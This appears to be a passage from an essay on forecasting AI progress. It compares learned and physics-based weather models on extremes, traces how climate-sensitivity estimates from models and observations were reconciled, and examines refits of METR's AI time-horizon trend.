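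Learned ensembles have overtaken the physical one too. Researchers usually score ensembles by the CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as 20 °C or 21 °C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that, for temperatures three days ahead in 2022, WeatherNext 2, a recent Google model, had a CRPS 25% lower than ECMWF's ensemble, and a model based on GenCast had one 17% lower. But a standard statistical correction of the physical forecasts lowered their CRPS by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement.

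### Records and missing storms

Meteorologists had good reason to expect physics-based models to keep their lead in unprecedented weather, because learned models have no past cases of it to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested this on temperatures and wind speeds in 2020 that broke the local record for the month, set between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. On these events, the physics-based model HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models at almost every forecast length.

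The learned models tended to forecast temperatures too close to normal, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues saw this as evidence that the forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events, "physics-based models remain indispensable".

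Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. They removed every weather map with an air pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which took out nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with the same number of maps deleted at random but the strong storms kept.

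They then tested the models on 20 real Category 5 storms, whose central pressure falls below 970 hectopascals. The versions trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980. When started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

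All these versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so nobody could have predicted from FourCastNet's routine scores that it would fail on the strongest storms. Similarly, an AI trend may have predicted the last few years well, but its users can't tell from that record whether a structural break is coming.

FourCastNet could, however, learn from storms in other oceans. Sun and colleagues trained further versions on data that lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. Both versions forecast Category 5 storms in the excluded ocean much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those of the version trained on the full data. Deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, didn't help, probably because they draw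 their energy from a different process. Past cases from elsewhere can therefore substitute for missing ones if the same mechanism produces both.

According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 more accurately than physical models overall, but less accurately for rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

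### How scoring changed the ranking

In October 2026, three preprints challenged the finding that physics-based models are better at forecasting weather records. Their main objection was to scoring forecasts only on the days when a record occurred, which favours forecasters who predict too many records. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. Many learned models are trained to minimise squared error, so their best single forecast is the average, 38 °C. There is a 16% chance of a record, and on record days the temperature averages about 41 °C, so even the best forecast is about 3 °C too low on average. On days above 42 °C, it is 4.7 °C too low on average. The error therefore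 grows with the margin above the record even if the model has no soft ceiling.

A careless forecaster who always predicts 41 °C has a typical error of 0.9 °C on record days, compared with 3.2 °C for the perfect forecast. Over all days, her typical error is 3.6 °C, compared with 2.0 °C for the perfect forecast, so who wins depends on which days the judge counts.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real forecasts. Zhang also led the earlier study. The paper compared HRES with three learned models on records over land in 2022, counting both missed records and false alarms. The results below are for heat records, pooled over forecasts one to ten days ahead.

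| Model | Type | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Physics | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | Learned | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | Learned | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | Learned | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but forecast about 50% more than occurred. It generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records. On a score that also penalises false alarms, it did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer forecast lengths. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Most of the differences disappeared when they corrected every model's tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes. The physical and learned forecasts contained roughly the same information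 about coming records, except that Pangu-Weather's contained less.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They repeated their test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. HRES also had fewer false alarms than GraphCast at any given rate of detection. The later work weakens their explanation more than their measurements. A good forecast of the average should produce an error that grows with the size of the record, so such an error isn't evidence that learned models can't extrapolate.

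Wessel and colleagues avoided the dilemma by comparing ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. In their comparison, the learned ensembles forecast heat records better than ECMWF's ensemble did. For predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than ECMWF's, and the GenCast-based model's was 21% lower. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Measurements from weather stations supported the ranking, which matters because the main comparison used ECMWF's own analysis as the truth and WeatherNext 2 had trained on earlier data of the same kind.

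After the statistical correction, the physical ensemble missed between 9% and 16% of records, which almost eliminated this gap. However, the corrected ensemble forecast heat records more often than they occurred, and its Brier score for records remained clearly worse than those of the learned ensembles.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast temperatures far above the old record. It compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's, scoring every day's forecast but only on the part beyond a chosen threshold. For heat two days ahead, the learned models were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's when the threshold was the old record, and 55% to 62% better when it was two standard deviations above the record.

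The larger figures are less impressive than they look, because only 28 observations in the whole test were that hot, and many may have come from the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the days when the extreme heat occurred, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse. For extreme cold, its forecasts had about half the error even on the days when it occurred.

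The choice of reference data can also change which model scores better. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth in their main test. When they used ECMWF's analysis instead, three of the four learned models generally did worse than the physical ensemble at the heat record, though most of those three did better than it again further beyond the record. In AI forecasting, METR's time horizon and OpenAI's record of its own work similarly imply different rates of AI improvement, so a forecast could score well against one and badly against the other.

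Physics-based models have kept more of their advantage in strong winds. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reexamined single forecasts for 2020, the physics-based model HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking winds whichever reference they used. This test still counts only days when a record was observed, so the forecaster's dilemma may explain part of the difference.

For tropical cyclones, learned models are better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will become. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN predicted positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the storms, but its peak winds were too weak and further from the reference than the ensemble's.

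More relevant data may correct this weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a worldwide database of past cyclones to its training data. The paper reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later for the same storms.

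None of these comparisons repeats the experiment of Sun and colleagues, who deleted every strong tropical storm from the training data and so left the model no similar cases to learn from. A local record can be ordinary weather somewhere else, so a model trained on the whole globe may have learned from similar cases. The October studies also use only one test year for records, 2022. They refute the general claim that learned models can't forecast beyond local records, but FourCastNet's failure remains the best evidence on events that have no precedent anywhere.

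The forecaster's dilemma also applies to AI. When time horizons grow faster than expected, the simulations that predicted an acceleration look accurate. To judge them fairly, we also have to count the times similar simulations predicted an acceleration that didn't happen.

### When knowing the causes helped

Physical weather models had well-tested equations and frequent scoring in these contests, two advantages that simulations of AI progress mostly lack. The equations matter more. Physicists know how air moves, and millions of forecasts have tested how well the models represent it. In a simulation of AI progress, the form of the equation relating research effort to better algorithms is a guess, and its parameters come from a few years of data.

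Frequent scoring improved weather forecasts even though the equations behind them were good. The correction that recovered many of the records ECMWF's forecasts had missed requires a long list of past forecasts and outcomes. AI forecasters could build such a list for the time horizon, because new models appear every few months, and use it to correct both trend fits and simulations. They can't build one for the arrival of an Automated Coder because that is a one-time event.

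Most of the evidence from these contests covers short periods. The weather tests extend to about two weeks, and the learned models' lead on heat records had shrunk to between 2% and 10% after ten days. We can't infer from this which kind of model would forecast better over several years. The research on technology costs does cover years, and the causal rule was only slightly better than the trend in that research.

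That near-tie and the deleted storms both suggest that a causal model needs data in which the cause varied separately from everything else. Wright's law gained little because production and time had usually risen together. FourCastNet could forecast strong Pacific storms when it had learned from Atlantic ones, which had the same mechanism.

A slowdown in the growth of computation partly meets this requirement. AI models in the same family have used different amounts of computation, and forecasters could also study other technologies whose inputs grew quickly at first and then more slowly. This is some reason to trust a simulation over a trend fit when chips become scarce.

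Forecasters have much less evidence about the feedback term. If AI systems take over most AI research, a trend fit will be like FourCastNet trained without strong storms, and its earlier accuracy will be no reason to trust it. The simulation won't have HRES's advantage either, because nobody has tested its equations at anything near that level of automation. Forecasters also can't learn from a comparable case, as FourCastNet could from storms in another ocean, because no earlier technology has taken over most of the research that improves it.

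## Climate sensitivity: how model ensembles and observations were reconciled

Climate scientists spent much of the 2010s on a disagreement like the one between AI simulations and trend fits. Their simulations predicted more warming than estimates based on past measurements did, and waiting to see which was right would have taken a century. The dispute is unusually well documented, and most of the gap between the two sets of estimates eventually closed.

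Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. The full warming takes centuries or longer because the deep ocean warms slowly. A related measure, the transient climate response, is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after growing by 1% a year for 70 years. It is lower because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point.

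### The energy budget

A climate model solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat around the globe. Modelling centres run the same experiments and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The models in its fifth round, CMIP5, had a median sensitivity of 3.2 °C in the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The alternative is to work out the sensitivity from past warming. Greenhouse gases trap heat, and scientists call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). As the planet warms, it sends more heat back to space, which offsets part of the forcing. The rest heats the Earth, mostly the oceans. For changes since the nineteenth century,

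ΔQ = ΔF − λΔT,

where ΔQ is the change in the rate at which the Earth takes up heat, ΔF is the change in forcing and ΔT is the warming. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat that escapes for each degree of warming. Once the planet has finished warming, it takes up no more heat. A doubling of carbon dioxide, with forcing F₂ₓ, therefore ends in a warming of F₂ₓ/λ. Taking λ from the past record gives

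sensitivity = F₂ₓ × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔQ).

*Energy budget constraints on climate response* (Otto et al., 2013) compared the years 2000–2009 with 1860–1879. The surface had warmed by 0.75 °C, forcing had risen by 1.95 W/m² and heat uptake by 0.65 W/m². The paper used 3.44 W/m² for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The estimate of climate sensitivity is therefore 3.44 × 0.75 / (1.95 − 0.65), or about 2.0 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.9 °C.

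Although this formula contains a physical law, it shares the main weakness of a trend fit, because it assumes that λ will stay the same as in the past. The estimate also depends on climate models. Otto and colleagues took their forcing from the average of the CMIP5 models, then added 0.3 W/m² because satellite data suggested that the models overstated the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight. The estimate rises to 2.4 °C without that adjustment, or falls to 1.8 °C with a different set of ocean measurements.

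### How large the gap was

The widest gap came from *Impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data on estimates* (Lewis, 2018), by Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, and the climate scientist Judith Curry. They compared 1869–1882 with 2007–2016, using revised estimates of forcing. Their best estimate of climate sensitivity was 1.50 °C with a standard temperature record and 1.66 °C with a version that filled the gaps in its coverage. Skeie (2018) fitted a simple energy-balance model to temperature and ocean data and found a mean of 2.0 °C.

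The range mattered as much as the best estimate. Most CMIP5 models fell inside Otto and colleagues' wide range, so that result alone gave little reason to reject the models. Lewis and Curry found a 95% upper limit of 2.7 °C, and more than half of the 31 models they examined exceeded it. If Lewis and Curry were right, future warming would be only 55% to 70% of what the models projected on average. The IPCC had already declined to give a best estimate of sensitivity in 2013 because the different kinds of evidence disagreed.

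### Comparing the same temperatures

Part of the gap came from comparing two different quantities. Modellers usually report near-surface air temperature for the whole globe. The standard observational record, HadCRUT4, combines air temperatures over land and sea ice with water temperatures over the open ocean. It also has few measurements from the Arctic, which is warming fast.

In *Reconciled climate response estimates from climate models and the energy budget* (2016), Richardson, Cowtan and colleagues processed the output of the CMIP5 models in the same way as the observations. They used water temperatures over the ocean and discarded model results wherever the observational record had no data. This lowered the models' median warming between 1861–1880 and 2000–2009 from 0.93 °C to 0.73 °C, close to the observed 0.75 °C.

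Richardson et al. (2016) estimated that air temperatures worldwide had risen 24% more than HadCRUT4 showed. Regions missing from the dataset accounted for about 15 percentage points of this, and the use of water temperatures instead of air temperatures over the oceans accounted for about 9. Correcting for both raised the observational estimate of the transient climate response from 1.34 °C to 1.66 °C, compared with an average of 1.8 °C in the models.

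The correction for missing regions is more secure than the one for water temperatures, since better coverage can confirm it. The correction for water temperatures depends on the models' own prediction that air warms faster than the sea beneath it, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledged that testing this would need new measurements over the oceans. In 2021 the IPCC judged that warming measured with the two kinds of temperature might differ by up to 10% in either direction. Lewis and Curry's estimate rose by about a tenth when they used a record without gaps, and they thought little bias remained.

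Cowtan and Jacobs (2020), in *Comment on "the impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data"*, noted that earlier studies had traced low estimates of climate sensitivity partly to uncertain forcing, the timing of the forcing and problems with the observations.

An older dispute shows how much observations can change. In the 1990s, John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville used satellite measurements to estimate the temperature of the lower atmosphere. Their record showed slight cooling since 1979, while climate models showed warming. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out that the satellites were gradually losing height, which made the air look cooler than it was. Correcting for this changed the trend up to 1995 from −0.05 °C to +0.07 °C a decade. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that Christy and Spencer had also wrongly corrected for changes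 in the time of day the satellites passed overhead. Christy and Spencer accepted this, and their trend rose from about 0.09 °C to 0.12 °C a decade.

These corrections removed only part of the conflict, and most models still show more warming in the lower atmosphere over the tropics than the satellites do. If researchers look for errors mainly in data that disagree with a model, their corrections will also tend to favour the model. The satellite corrections are convincing because researchers could check the orbits without using a climate model.

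### The pattern effect

The most important correction was to the assumption that λ is constant. The amount of heat that escapes to space depends on where the planet warms as well as how much, which climate scientists call the pattern effect.

In recent decades, the western tropical Pacific has warmed while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have cooled. Warm air rises over the western Pacific and spreads heat through the upper atmosphere, where it escapes easily to space. The warmer air high up also helps low clouds form over the cooler eastern Pacific, and these clouds reflect sunlight. Both effects increase λ. Climate models predict that the cooler regions will eventually warm too, which would reduce λ and raise the sensitivity.

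Armour (2017), in *Energy budget constraints on climate sensitivity in light of inconstant climate feedbacks*, tested the energy-budget method on 21 CMIP5 models whose long-term sensitivity he could calculate separately. He applied the method 100 years into simulations in which carbon dioxide grew by 1% a year, then compared each estimate with the model's long-term sensitivity. The long-term value was 26% higher on average, with a range of 0% to 89% across models.

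The formula gave sensitivities between 2.1 and 3.8 °C for these models, all within the range Otto and colleagues had found for the real Earth. The models had looked too sensitive partly because scientists had compared their long-term sensitivity with an estimate of a smaller quantity.

Andrews, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for changing temperature patterns increases historical estimates of climate sensitivity*, went further by using the actual pattern of warming. They ran eight atmosphere-only models with observed sea temperatures and sea ice from 1871 to 2010. They kept greenhouse gases and other forcings constant, so any change in the heat leaving the planet came from the change in temperature. For six of the models, they could compare the results with a simulation of a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide in the full version of the model, which included the ocean.

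With the historical pattern, the eight models had an apparent sensitivity of 1.6 to 2.2 °C. In the quadrupling simulations, the six full models had sensitivities of 2.4 to 4.6 °C, about 67% higher on average. We would therefore expect a low estimate from the historical record even if the true sensitivity were around 3 °C.

The average difference in λ was 0.64 W/m² per degree. In the worked example, λ is 1.30/0.75, or 1.73. Subtracting 0.64 leaves 1.09 and raises the estimated sensitivity from 2.0 °C to about 3.1 °C. The published corrections to Otto and colleagues' estimates are below. Armour made the first two, and the first includes Richardson and colleagues' temperature correction. Andrews and colleagues made the last.

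| Period | Correction | Best estimate | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | None | 2.0 °C | 1.2–3.9 °C |
| 2000–2009 | Temperature measure | 2.5 °C | 1.5–4.8 °C |
| 2000–2009 | Temperature measure and changing feedback | 2.9 °C | 1.7–7.1 °C |
| 1970–2009 | None | 1.9 °C | 0.9–5.0 °C |
| 1970–2009 | Observed pattern of warming | 3.2 °C | 1.5–8.1 °C |

The corrections moved the best estimates close to the models' estimates but also made the ranges much wider. They removed most of the evidence that the models were too sensitive but added little evidence that they were right.

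The correction is also somewhat circular. As Armour acknowledged, no observation can show how λ will change in the future, so the size of the correction has to come from climate models. Lewis and Curry argued that Armour had miscalculated the models' change in feedback and that the proper figure was under 10%. Allowing for that change raised their own estimate only to 1.76 °C.

Lewis (2018) also disputed the larger correction in Andrews and colleagues' study. He argued that if climate models simulate natural variability realistically, it can't explain most of the difference between the observed pattern and the modeled one. The models might instead have the wrong historical forcing or the wrong response to it, or the sea-temperature data might be inaccurate.

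This objection is serious because the models have trouble reproducing the observed cooling in the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean, but it doesn't validate the simple energy-budget estimate. Andrews and colleagues gave the models the observed temperature pattern rather than having them predict it. Their correction depends on whether the models correctly simulate how clouds respond to a given pattern, and on whether warming in the cooler regions will eventually catch up.

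### Combining the evidence

By 2020, climate scientists had better evidence that came from neither the historical record nor the models' overall results. In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined studies of individual processes, such as how clouds respond to warming, with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from the climates of the distant past.

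They first chose a single definition of "sensitivity", because earlier studies had often used the word for different things. They defined it as the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, estimated by extrapolating from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling to the point at which the planet would stop taking up heat. This approximates the equilibrium value but is closer to the timescale that matters for the next century.

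Researchers combined the evidence with Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability according to how likely each piece of evidence would be under each possible answer. As an invented example, suppose we are choosing between sensitivities of 2 °C and 3 °C, which start out equally likely. The ice-age evidence is twice as likely if the answer is 3 °C, the cloud evidence is four times as likely if it is 3 °C, and the historical record is 1.5 times as likely if it is 2 °C. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the odds in favour of 3 °C are 2 × 4 / 1.5, or about 5 to 1. If the ice-age evidence adds nothing because it relies on the same assumptions as the cloud evidence, the odds are only about 2.7 to 1.

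Sherwood and colleagues tested how their estimate changed if the three lines of evidence depended on each other, or if one was left out. They used climate models mainly to predict what we would observe at a given climate sensitivity, and avoided taking the strength of important feedbacks from models unless other evidence supported it. Even so, they warned that an error in the models could affect all three lines.

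The main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C in the tests. All three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2 °C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C was the amount of cooling at the peak of the last ice age.

Lewis disagreed again in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022). He kept Sherwood and colleagues' equations but changed the starting probabilities, corrected what he considered an error in their calculation, and replaced some of their inputs with values he thought more recent or better justified. His median was 2.16 °C, with the middle two-thirds of the probability between 1.75 and 2.7 °C. That range barely overlaps the one in Sherwood and colleagues' assessment.

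Two teams can therefore use the same equations and reach quite different answers. A formal method of combining evidence still requires judgement, but it shows where the judgements differ. Anyone deciding between these two estimates can compare their inputs one by one, which was much harder when one side had a climate model and the other a formula.

### Models that ran too hot

In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, much closer to the models' estimates than to Lewis's. But by then some models had sensitivities higher than the evidence supported. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues reported that the sensitivities of 27 models from the new round, CMIP6, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, with ten above 4.5 °C. The high values arose mainly because low clouds reflected less sunlight as the simulated planet warmed, especially outside the tropics.

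Newer and more detailed models had made the ensemble a less reliable guide to future temperatures. Several of the most sensitive models also simulated too much warming in recent decades, although some matched the earlier record fairly well because aerosol cooling offset part of their warming.

Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020), in *Climate sensitivity of GFDL's CM4.0*, found problems with both the observational energy-budget method and CM4.0, a CMIP6 model. When they applied the method to CM4.0, it significantly underestimated the model's known sensitivity, as expected from the pattern effect. But CM4.0 also warmed too much over recent decades, most likely because its transient response was too high. So even if an observational method underestimates sensitivity, the model it disagrees with may still be wrong.

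In 2013 the IPCC kept the models' range and only lowered its confidence in it. In 2021, faced with the hot models, it stopped treating the raw ensemble as its forecast. It adjusted the model projections according to how well each model reproduced past warming, then combined them with projections from a simpler model set to match its own assessment of climate sensitivity.

Researchers who study the effects of climate change often kept using the simple average of all the models. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues criticised this in a 2022 comment in *Nature* on the "hot model" problem. They recommended either using only models with a transient response in the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C, or reporting effects at a given level of warming instead of at a given date. A hot model may reach 2 °C of warming too early but still give useful information about rainfall in a world that is 2 °C warmer.

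### Performance and independence

Instead of excluding models, forecasters can give them different weights. In 2017 Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a scheme that rewards a model for matching observations and reduces its weight if it resembles other models in the ensemble. They tried it on projections of Arctic sea ice. Before the weights are scaled to add up to one, each model's weight is

exp(−D²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S²/σ_S²)).

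D is the distance between the model's results and the observations. S is the distance between the model's results and another model's, and the sum runs over all the other models. The two σ terms set how quickly the weights change with these distances.

Suppose models A and B are copies of each other and predict 4 °C of warming, while C is unrelated and predicts 2.5 °C. A simple average gives 3.5 °C. Counting A and B as one model, as the formula's denominator does, gives 3.25 °C. Now suppose A and B are each 1.5σ_D away from the observations and C is only 0.5σ_D away. The weighted average falls to about 2.7 °C. Doubling σ_D raises it to 3.1 °C, so the result can depend heavily on σ_D, which researchers have to choose. They can test their choice by treating one model's projection as the truth and checking which weights on the other models would have predicted it best.

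Climate models aren't independent of one another. Modelling centres copy each other's code, and some submit several versions of one model. If ten models share a faulty treatment of clouds, their agreement is weak evidence about real clouds. This lack of independence is partly why Armour declined to treat the spread of CMIP5 models as a reliable measure of uncertainty.

But two groups may also independently build good models that give similar results because both are close to the truth. A formula based only on results would reduce the weights of these models too. Information about how models were built can help distinguish them from models that share code.

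Choosing observations for the performance part is also difficult. If natural variability temporarily slowed past warming, testing models against that warming will favour those with too low a sensitivity. Matching the average temperature or rainfall of the present climate isn't enough, because a model can do this and still respond wrongly to extra carbon dioxide.

### Separating physics from emissions

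A climate model also needs a forecast of emissions, so it can predict the wrong temperature even if its physics is right. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined this problem by comparing 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened afterwards.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rise in temperature over time. Hausfather and colleagues then compared warming per unit of forcing, which removes most of the error in assumed emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

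The best-known example is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues, whose middle scenario predicted about 50% too much warming. Much of the error came from assuming too much growth in methane and in chlorofluorocarbons. Governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol. The model's relation between forcing and warming was close to the observed one.

This adjustment is fair for judging the physics, but it makes the forecasts look more useful than they were. Someone who used Hansen's 1988 projection to decide how high to build a sea wall needed a forecast of emissions as well as physics, and would have planned for too much warming. Both scores are worth reporting, because the adjusted score measures the quality of the physics and the unadjusted score measures how well the forecast would have served people at the time. An AI simulation could receive an adjusted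 score too, if its author reran it with the amount of computation that companies actually used.

### A new test from satellites

More recent evidence comes from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends to space. Satellites have tracked changes in this imbalance since the early 2000s. According to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, it is now raising global temperatures by a record 0.27 °C a decade.

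Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared the trend in Earth's energy imbalance from 2001 to 2023 with climate models and found that models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce it. The failure was clearest when they separated the trend into absorbed sunlight and escaping heat. Both have increased, and the two changes partly cancel, so a model could match the total despite errors in both parts. This is harder when each part is compared separately.

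The models that had the most trouble matching the observed trend in Earth's energy imbalance had sensitivities below about 2.5 °C, which is evidence against Lewis's median of 2.16 °C. This test is directly relevant to clouds, which are the largest source of uncertainty about future warming, as CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) explains.

It doesn't settle the question, however. Cleaner air contains fewer aerosol particles, which reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. A model that underestimates this change could simulate too small a trend even if its sensitivity is right. Natural variability may also have contributed to the trend, which covers only 23 years. The title of Myhre and colleagues' paper says the trend "may provide a constraint", which seems about right. The result makes a low sensitivity less likely, but a few decades of satellite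 data aren't enough on their own to rule it out.

### Applying the method to AI

AI forecasters can apply the observational method to the model's own output, as climate researchers did in the comparison that most narrowed the gap between model and observational estimates. Suppose a simulation forecasts an Automated Coder for 2028 and a trend fit forecasts one for 2031. The forecaster can have the simulation produce time horizons for 2023 to 2026, fit a straight line to them and extend it to the same threshold. If this line also gives 2031, the trend fit would have given that date even if the simulation were exactly right. The later date is therefore no evidence against the simulation, just as a low energy-budget estimate was little evidence against a climate sensitivity of 3 °C.

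If the simulated horizons grow much faster than METR's measurements over those years, the simulation has the same problem as the hot models. Its author should correct it or give it less weight, however detailed its account of AI research is. Before comparing the forecasts, she should check that both use the same tasks, success rate and definition of an Automated Coder, since a mismatch could create a false disagreement.

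A simulation that passes these tests could still have the wrong feedback term. Climate scientists had the same problem with λ and turned to evidence about clouds and past climates, such as the ice ages. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the past climates. Their closest equivalent to the cloud studies is direct measurement of how much AI speeds up research, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is still very uncertain.

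Climate scientists could also rely on the conservation of energy. Heat that the Earth absorbs must either escape or warm something, so they can check satellite estimates of the energy imbalance against ocean temperature measurements. No such law connects research effort to AI capability, so if a modeller assumes too much algorithmic progress, the error may not cause a discrepancy elsewhere that another researcher could measure.

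The AI record is also much shorter. Thermometer records cover more than 150 years, yet the energy-budget estimate of sensitivity still ranged from 1.5 to 8.1 °C once Andrews and colleagues allowed for the pattern effect. METR's time-horizon data start with models from 2019, and AI systems have done a substantial share of AI research for only a small part of the time since then.

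## Refitting AI trends: how far the data support a line

Most trend fits of AI progress use METR's time horizons. Since early 2026, researchers inside and outside METR have refitted the data with different tasks, curves and assumptions about human working times. Their results show which parts of the trend depend on those choices.

### From test results to a doubling time

The logistic curve that METR fits to each AI model's results has two parameters, h and β. In a March 2026 analysis, METR gave the chance p of success at a task that takes a person time t as

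p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

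METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by regression. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends heavily on the year the data start. The table shows the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 for its original 170 tasks and for the enlarged set of 228. The last two columns use the enlarged set to extend the line from Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, to a working month of 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer.

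| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Wait from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |

The longest window has the most data but averages a slow period with a faster one, while the shortest reflects the recent pace but contains few models. Only 11 models in the enlarged set led the field when they came out. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

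Choosing a window also involves a judgement about causes. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing spending, because a company can't multiply a large budget as quickly as a small one. A forecaster who extends the line since 2024 assumes that this limit won't slow growth before her target date.

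The slope also depends on the tasks, as the table shows. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the new estimate also covered somewhat fewer models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

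### How far one horizon can move

METR's March analysis followed the discovery that a penalty in the fitting procedure had made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
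| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because counting more of the model's attempts as successes shortens its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower. With few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting the easy tasks as successes makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and almost doubles the 80% horizon.

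About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained its model on them. Removing these tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The larger drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Even so, a few of the 228 tasks accounted for nearly five hours of Opus 4.6's horizon.

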